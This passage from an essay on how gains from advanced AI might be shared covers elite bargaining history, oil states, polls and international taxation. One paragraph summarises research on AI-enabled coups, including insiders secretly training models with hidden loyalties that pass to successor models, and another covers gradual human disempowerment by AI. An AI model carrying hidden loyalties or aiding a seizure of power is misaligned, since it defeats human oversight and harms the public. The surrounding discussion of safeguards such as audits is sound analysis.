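1. People with wealth and power have shared them largely because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate.
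2. Advanced AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce the tax revenue.
3. So once such AI exists, sharing will depend on the goodwill of those who control it, or on institutions that people built beforehand.

The argument is more about bargaining power than income. As Growiec and colleagues observe, labour is naturally spread across the population because nobody can accumulate brains. A factory owner who wants a thousand people's work has to reach agreement with all of them, but could get the same work from AI just by paying for the computing.

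### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century the rich of western Europe gave the vote to people who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent revolution. A promise of higher payments to the poor would not have been credible, because the rich could stop paying once the unrest ended. Giving the poor the vote let them decide on future taxes.

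In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can threaten revolt only in some years. Suppose a poor person earns 50 a year, taxes on the rich can add at most 30, and a revolution, which destroys much of the country's capital, would leave each poor person with 65 a year. With the vote, the poor get 80 every year. If the rich keep power, they pay the extra 30 only in years when a revolt threatens. If that happens one year in ten, the poor average 53, so they would do better to revolt, and the rich have to give them the vote to prevent it. If it happens eight years in ten, the poor average 74 and can accept the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state without giving workers real power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

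The British evidence fits fairly well. Years of riots came before the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of the rise. By rough historical estimates, the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

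Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear was not the only motive for extending the vote, and that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially when women got the vote. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy doesn't uniformly reduce inequality after tax.

Retired people are another difficulty for the first premise. They do little paid work and seldom riot, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions, because pensioners vote. But these governments still depend on working people, many of whom are the pensioners' children. Nobody has seen how well votes protect people when a government needs no one's work.

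### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer.

Income from natural resources doesn't always leave the population poor. On the website Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, have had long-serving autocrats, and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle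 kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in the Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt, which is what Acemoglu and Robinson would expect.

Norway shares its oil wealth without any such threat. Its public fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969. Alaska, too, already had elections and independent courts when its oil money began to arrive. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic ones did not. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* cites studies in which resource-rich democracies manage their wealth more prudently, though it warns that flaws in many of these studies make firm conclusions difficult.

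This is good news for countries, such as the United States, that are already democratic when AI starts to replace workers. But oil has never replaced soldiers, police officers or officials, so even the worst oil state still needs some of its people. Its oil may also run out, which gives its rulers a reason to educate their citizens.

### How people could lose their influence

Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives as oil, only stronger. They call this the intelligence curse. Schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, and a government that taxes wages recovers some of what it spends on them. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would no longer get that return from educating people. Parents may still want human teachers, as Imas expects, but the government would have less reason to pay for them. Taxes on companies made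 up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the company share towards the level of an oil state as a sign that the curse had begun.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models how a government that represents only the owners of capital would respond if people resisted. The government can limit automation, share the proceeds or suppress dissent. Suppose that workers stay peaceful if they receive 40 per cent of national income, and that suppressing them would cost 10 per cent. If wages make up 35 per cent, the owners do better to pay workers the missing 5 per cent than to suppress them. If automation cuts wages to 20 per cent, the owners would have to pay another 20 per cent to keep the peace, and repression would cost half as much.

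In the model, more automation therefore favours repression, and a growing stock of capital eventually leads the owners to support a coup against democracy. The exceptions are when repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak, in which case small payments are enough. Real governments have used both repression and compensation. The Mexican state used force when miners feared that machines would replace them, while American officials responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. The model's most questionable assumption is that the owners act together through a government they fully control.

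Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over governments and markets without anyone planning it. They say these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both systems need human work. Police officers can refuse an order, and a company that treats its staff badly may lose them. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI will tend to outcompete those that don't, and each handover weakens these checks. For example, a minister might still sign every law, but if AI drafts laws too complicated for people to understand, only another AI can check them.

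They also think that a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising, which helps them weaken the rules that limit them. Even redistribution can leave citizens with less influence over their government. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If it supports them with money from AI companies instead, they depend on the government, which can threaten to withdraw that support.

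So far this is mostly an argument from incentives and historical analogies, since labour's share of income has hardly moved. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to test it, such as measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. If mass unemployment caused a slump or a political revolt, AI investment might stall, which would give people time to respond. That seems plausible if jobs are lost suddenly, but less so if a few more occupations decline each year.

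*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. In the past, anyone seizing power has needed many people's help. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If a plot needs a thousand people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

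A head of state could openly build an army of machines that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the models could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or one group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and his co-authors recommend outside audits for hidden loyalties, military AI that obeys the law instead of an individual, and shared access to the best systems among several bodies that can check one another. Coups may be easier to guard against than a gradual loss of influence, because they require particular acts that a law can forbid and an inspector can look for. A gradual loss could come from thousands of sensible decisions to use AI, which would be much harder to outlaw.

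### The reply that a tiny share is enough

Optimists can reply that sharing would cost the owners very little. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, from about $120 trillion a year to $12,000 trillion, one per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that would be about $14,600 each a year, which is more than most people live on now. A hundredfold increase would take 156 years at 3 per cent annual growth, but 25 years at 20 per cent. The payment would buy less if the rich bid up the price of land and other things that remain scarce.

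Drago and Laine argue that a country which taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals. This is a weak objection to sharing a small part of the gains. If an owner's fortune would grow by 20 per cent a year, giving 1 per cent of the gains to the public lowers that growth to 19.8 per cent. After a century, a rival who started with the same wealth and gave nothing would be only 18 per cent richer.

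Charity might even be enough, since the owners of a tenth of all wealth could supply the 1 per cent by giving away a tenth of their income. Some rich people, including Anthropic's founders, already promise far more. But business leaders' present priorities are not very encouraging. Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* reports a survey in which 63 per cent of the public wanted companies to reinvest gains from AI in workers, while corporate leaders preferred research and development (72 per cent) and returns to shareholders (54 per cent). Those answers concern ordinary profits. The same people might be more generous if they had a hundred times as much, though recipients can't compel a donor to continue.

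Only a government could compel everybody to pay, and it would need to be stronger than the owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the hopeful view that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Property law also restrains the powerful, because owners rely on the same courts to protect them from one another. An owner who helps to destroy those courts risks losing everything to a stronger owner. The rich therefore have a reason to keep the law in force, though they could exclude everyone else from its protection, as slave-owning societies excluded slaves.

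AI could also help citizens organise by finding evidence of corruption, translating between groups or negotiating a common list of demands. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a revolt needs enough people to join at once, and each hesitates because the others might stay at home. Better communication would help them coordinate, but a stronger threat of revolt also makes the owners in the model more likely to choose repression. Organising is safer where people can use it to win elections, and it will do more good while governments still need human police officers and soldiers.

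### Whether relative position matters

Suppose that in the hundredfold example, one person in a thousand owns everything and receives the other 99 per cent. Each owner then gets about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 99,000 times as much as everyone else. If the others have good food, housing and medicine, it isn't obvious that they should mind. Mowshowitz says he wouldn't, provided the owners couldn't rule him.

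That condition is hard to meet. An owner with $1.4 billion a year can spend a lot on elections, lawyers and private security, and the people who receive $14,600 can't match it. If the owners want to end the payment, the recipients will have no wages to fall back on and no work to withhold. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that Laine's site later included in revised form, makes a related point. It focuses mainly on society's weaker incentive to care about people and the smaller scope for social change, and less on inequality between individuals.

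In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live as well as they do now or better, while AI systems direct nearly all economic activity towards other ends. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much one values people running their own affairs. But it could turn into what they call absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

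### Which promises would last

Promising to share later costs a company much less than keeping the promise. The windfall clause described earlier has an expected cost of $4 billion when a company signs it, but the company would owe $400 billion if payment came due, so its financial incentive to find a way out would be a hundred times larger. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that harmful institutions often persist because of this kind of commitment problem.

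OpenAI has already replaced one such promise. When it first took outside investment, it capped what investors could earn and said that any profit beyond the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26 per cent of the company's shares. Suppose the cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company earned $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $19 trillion under the old promise, but its shares would bring it only $5.2 trillion. If the company earned $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, while its shares would bring it $260 billion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit in ordinary futures but much worse if profits are enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for.

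Arrangements differ in how hard it is to undo them:

| Arrangement | What its opponents would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | Change the company's policy or structure | The people who made the promise can often release themselves from it. |
| An ordinary tax law | Win one vote in the legislature | The next government may have other priorities. |
| A constitutional rule | In the US, win two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | It is just as hard to adopt, or to correct if the wording is bad. |
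| Shares in a public fund | Take back property that the public already owns, or dilute it by issuing new shares cheaply | Officials can spend the money on something else. |
| Shares in personal accounts | Take property from millions of voters | Owners may sell unless the law prevents it. |

The details matter because a law can protect a fund without protecting the payments from it, as in Alaska. In 1976 the state's voters wrote the Permanent Fund into the constitution, which lets the state use the principal only for investments that earn income. The yearly dividend to residents has no such protection. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor cut it to about half of what the usual formula would have paid, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was allowed to.

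Transferring shares today is more binding than promising future profits, because the original owners would have to take the shares back instead of just failing to pay. Independent managers and an equal payment fixed by law would also make it harder for a government to reward its supporters or punish its critics, the danger Kulveit and colleagues see in redistribution. None of these arrangements would restrain someone who controls enough force to ignore the courts. France gave all men the vote in 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. Precautions against an AI-enabled coup therefore also protect any scheme for sharing wealth.

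Workers probably have more bargaining power now than they will later if AI replaces them. Nearly every business still needs people, and so do armies and tax offices. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, people should ask for a lasting claim instead of a temporary payment while they still have that power.

### What Americans say they want

A large majority of Americans support the most ambitious version of such a claim, at least when a pollster describes it briefly. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults conducted from 18 to 29 June. Respondents said whether they supported a proposed bill that would require AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a version of the question that named Bernie Sanders as the bill's sponsor.

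| Wording | All adults | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Without Sanders's name | 69% | 59% |
| With Sanders's name | 64% | 48% |

The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.8 percentage points. If about half the sample got each version, the margin for each is closer to 4 points, so chance could explain much of the five-point gap among all adults, but not majorities this large.

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) notes that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in detail. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned critics' warnings that the transfer would violate property rights, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Many Americans also hold shares in these companies through their pensions.

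Other surveys find wide support for sharing but differ on which method people prefer. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could choose any of seven requests for policymakers. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend, and only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned towards ownership stakes and retraining. Blue Rose Research (2026), however, concludes from its polling that voters want government to protect them and level the playing field, not to run the industry or hand out cheques.

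Critics such as Zuckerman suspect that the companies' offers of shares are meant to protect them from regulation. The Verasight survey in June didn't cover these offers, but it did cover the companies' proposals for regulating AI. Some 43 per cent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were a genuine attempt to protect the public.

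Supporters of public ownership disagree about whether shares are the right tool. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, don't oppose taking the shares but think there are better ways to reach the senator's goals. (Nathan Sanders, the co-author, is not the senator.)

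A self-interested offer can still do lasting good. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from the socialists. The system outlived both him and the empire, but Germany also continued to need its workers. A company's gift of shares would deserve more trust if the company gave up control of them immediately and got no promise of lighter regulation in return.

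## How the gains would divide between countries

Whether the gains from AI are "broadly shared" depends on who is counted. Sanders's fund and Trump Accounts would share wealth from AI among Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's people. In the earlier example, a tax on the gains from AI could pay every American about $8,800 a year. Divided among all 8.2 billion people, the same money would come to about $366 each. Few Americans would notice that amount, but it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by a third.

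Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that every person has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. In their view, the opportunity to benefit isn't enough, so a free chatbot would not meet the claim of somebody without electricity. Their reasons include extreme poverty, the luck of where a person is born, and the fact that inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated. Their argument from human rights is strongest where people lack food, medicine or schooling, and they accept that it loses its force once people have these things. It is therefore a better argument for a minimum than for any particular division of the wealth above it.

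### How poor countries have caught up

Catch-up growth happens when poor countries grow faster than rich ones, as they have on average for about 75 years. Trammell and Patel explain that a rich country has to invent something new to grow, while a poor one can import existing machines and methods and has plenty of workers to use them. South Korea and China grew this way, largely by making goods for export.

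A simple model shows why investment would flow to poor countries and raise wages there. Suppose output per worker is k^0.4, where k is the amount of machinery per worker, and two countries use machinery equally well. The poor country has k = 1 and the rich one k = 32. Output per worker is only four times as high in the rich country, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. One more machine would add eight times as much output in the poor country, so investors have good reason to put it there. Once k reaches 32 in the poor country too, wages there will have quadrupled.

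If machines can work without people, poor countries lose this advantage. A robot produces the same amount in either country, so investors gain nothing by sending it to the one with idle workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. In the example, the income gap would then grow from fourfold to about 32-fold, even if both countries were getting richer.

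Foreign investment would also do less for the country that receives it. A foreign company with a clothing factory sends its profits home but pays wages locally. An automated factory would pay little locally except rent, taxes and electricity bills.

Some poor countries could lose income outright. In *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022) worry that these countries' terms of trade, the price of their exports relative to their imports, could worsen. Suppose a country exports 100 million shirts a year at $5 each and spends the $500 million on medicine and machinery. If automated factories elsewhere can make shirts for $3, the country has to match that price, and its shirts pay for 40 per cent fewer imports. Its customers save $200 million, so they could compensate the country in full. But these customers live abroad, and Korinek and colleagues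 consider such compensation politically very difficult. They advise developing countries to stop relying on export manufacturing and use AI to improve farming and services as well.

Countries with valuable natural resources may do better. The Gulf states, for example, attract data centres with cheap energy. Trammell and Patel don't expect this to help poor countries much, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries (about half in South Africa). Still, 5 per cent of world output is about $6 trillion. Divided among the poorer half of humanity, that would be roughly $1,460 a year each, which is a lot of money to them. The bigger problem is that resources are unevenly spread, so Malawi gets no income from Qatar's gas.

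Catch-up growth ends only if machines can do nearly all the work. Until then, AI could speed up catch-up growth, since poor countries are poor partly because they have too few engineers, managers and other experts.

### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

An AI doctor helps someone who has no doctor much more than someone who can quickly see a good human one. Poor countries sometimes adopt a new technology faster because they have less of the old one. In the June discussion with Patel, Imas pointed out that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany.

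Some early evidence comes from health care and farming. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant over nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. That year, India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, who could use them to decide when to plant.

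The most detailed evidence on teaching comes from Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Students shared a device in pairs, and their teacher planned the lesson and led the discussion. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, tested all the students before and after the trial.

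The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is high partly because students there usually learn so little in a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be from about two months of progress to more than two years.

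Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. By the trial's estimates, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who began one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. Google was also testing its own product, although it published its analysis plan in advance. The AEA RCT Registry lists complete results for 1,423 students, about four-fifths of those who enrolled.

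Other experiments have been less successful. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which students who had practised with AI did no better than others on an exam they took without it. In another, with 95 undergraduates, AI raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations when students followed a structured method and had almost no effect when they didn't. The results seem to depend heavily on how people organise the lessons, and Google considers the teachers in Sierra Leone as essential as the software. So AI tutors may help least in schools that have no competent teacher, where the need is greatest. About two billion people also lack internet access.

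### Who uses AI and who owns the computers

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, were using AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap of 12.1 percentage points was up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 and 10.6 in the second, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Proportionally, though, AI use grew almost as fast in the South, where the share of people using it rose by about 9 per cent between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 11 per cent in the North.

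The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but it came 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries by the share of people who use AI, with 31.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates came first, with 70.1 per cent.

Ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than use of AI. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. The rest of the world, with about four-fifths of the population, had about 10 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The gap is unlikely to close soon, since the Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

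A student in Freetown can use a data centre in Virginia, so the location of data centres matters less for access than for income and control. The host country can tax them, and its government can cut off foreign users, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

Countries that sell office work to foreign companies have the most to lose in the near term. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs nearly two million people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced ones improved most. This may make the agents more valuable, but if the number of problems stays the same, the employer needs about 13 per cent fewer hours of work.

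Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, an online marketplace through which companies often hire freelancers abroad. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in the most exposed occupations got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. The study used data from 2023 or earlier, when AI could seldom handle a whole assignment, so we can probably infer little from it about the effect of current systems. If a bank in Ohio now replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the bank's owners and customers get the savings, and no American unemployment scheme covers the people who lose their jobs.

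### Why national redistribution stops at the border

Governments mostly tax profits where companies have their headquarters or record their earnings. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that Google pays over 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the home country of an AI company has no exclusive claim to its profits, since the company may depend on workers, data, minerals and public research in many other countries. But the home country collects most of the tax and spends nearly all of it on its own people. In 2024, rich countries gave about a third of one per cent of their national income in official aid.

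In Growiec and colleagues' model, foreign ownership of AI has the same effect on incomes within a country as ownership by autonomous AI systems that keep the money for themselves. If AI earns $10 billion a year in a country and residents own only 10 per cent of it, they receive $1 billion whether the rest belongs to foreigners or to the AI systems. Under foreign ownership, official statistics might even show a fairly equal society, because the people who got rich would live abroad.

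The two cases do differ politically. Foreign owners often need local permission to do business, and they have governments that can sign treaties. Growiec and colleagues also leave out what residents earn from investments abroad, which may be the best way for a poor country to get a share.

In the discussion with Patel, Trammell recommended that countries outside the AI supply chain give priority to buying a stake in the world's AI economy, through a public fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases, while still training people to use AI. Finding the money would be difficult. Investing $100 for every Nigerian would cost about $24 billion, nearly two-thirds of the country's federal budget for 2025. If the shares then became twenty times as valuable and paid out 4 per cent of their new value each year, each person would receive $80 a year.

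A poor country could also tax the foreign-owned machines on its territory, but Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more easily once it no longer needs skilled workers nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all her earnings in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about eight years, or after about seven months if it earns 100 per cent. The country that attracted the most capital might also soon become too powerful for the others to punish.

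### Proposals for sharing across borders

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what countries could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The table lists the main proposals and who would have to agree to them.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to AI models | Developers, and governments that control exports | Generic HIV drugs |
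| Shared computing centres | Donors, and governments that license chip exports | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Progressive global corporate tax | Nearly all large economies, above all the United States | The global minimum tax |
| Windfall commitments to people everywhere | Each company's board and shareholders | OpenAI's cap on profits, which it later removed |
| A United Nations fund for AI | The governments and companies that would pay | COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme |

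Cheap access is the easiest benefit to arrange, because developers want more customers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, suggests lower prices in poor countries and notes that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. HIV drugs are an encouraging precedent. A year's treatment cost about $10,000 in 2000, but in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350, and prices later fell much further. Copying a model costs even less than making a generic drug, though someone has to pay for the computers that run it.

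*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore recommends public computing centres that serve developing countries, funded partly by development banks. A $1 billion centre would cost about 0.15 per cent of what the American companies are spending this year. It couldn't train a rival to the best models, but it could run open models and adapt them to local languages.

Sharing the chips that computing centres need conflicts with national competition. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the limits in May and in July began to promote exports of American AI, partly to keep other countries from relying on China. A poor country may benefit from this rivalry as long as the United States and China both want its business. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use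 shared AI to pressure the countries that depend on it, and that sharing the most capable systems could spread dangerous abilities.

### What happened to the global minimum tax

The plan for a global corporate tax builds on an agreement that more than 140 countries reached through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The agreement's first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers there, up to a total of a quarter of each company's profit above 10 per cent of revenue. If an AI company earned $80 billion on revenue of $200 billion, $60 billion of its profit would be above that threshold, and countries would share the right to tax $15 billion. A country with 4 per cent of the company's sales could tax $600 million. A very poor country with 0.01 per cent of the sales could tax only $1.5 million, so even a successful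 Pillar One would mostly move revenue between fairly rich countries.

Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Windfall Trust wants to raise this rate over time for the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 per cent, and to give customers' countries up to half of the profits that Pillar One covers. The tax would then be progressive, because large companies would pay a higher rate than small ones. The large companies might respond by splitting up.

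The agreement has since weakened considerably. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. In June 2025 the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt American multinationals from Pillar Two, after Congress drafted a retaliatory tax. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies, so a higher minimum rate would do little to tax AI profits unless the United States dropped its opposition. Windfall Trust accepts that its plan is unrealistic for now and hopes a severe economic shock would make governments more willing to adopt it.

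A country can tax AI services without waiting for a treaty. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, favours taxing AI where people use it, since most countries have neither the chips nor the AI companies. If a country's residents spend $500 million a year on foreign AI services, a 16 per cent tax would raise up to $80 million a year. But residents would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices, and the United States may retaliate. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

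### Gifts and bargains

Windfall commitments don't require a treaty. A payment of about $50 a person, as in the earlier example, would give someone living on $3 a day more than two weeks' income. But the share transfers that OpenAI discussed and Elon Musk promised would benefit Americans, and Congress seems very unlikely to let hundreds of billions of dollars go abroad if many Americans have just lost their jobs.

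The United Nations has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could discuss benefit sharing. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. That is less than half of one per cent of what the American companies are spending on computing this year. The UN can't make anyone contribute, and in September 2025 the United States told the UN that it rejects global governance of AI.

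Vaccine sharing shows how such a fund can fail even when most governments support it. COVAX set out to deliver two billion doses of COVID vaccine by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had already reserved much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports when its own deaths surged. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI models are much easier to copy than vaccines, but computing power can run short as vaccine doses did, and a government would probably supply its own hospitals and army first.

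Poor countries may get a larger share of the gains from AI if they offer something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that many international agreements are exchanges like this. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, countries can ask for a share of the benefits when foreigners use their plants and other genetic resources. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, the organisation's members agreed on a system in which manufacturers that use the samples promise the organisation part of their vaccine production in a pandemic.

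With AI, a country could offer minerals, electricity or data, or agree to enforce safety rules on its territory. Enforcement could be valuable even from a very poor country, because someone there who misuses a dangerous model could do harm anywhere in the world.
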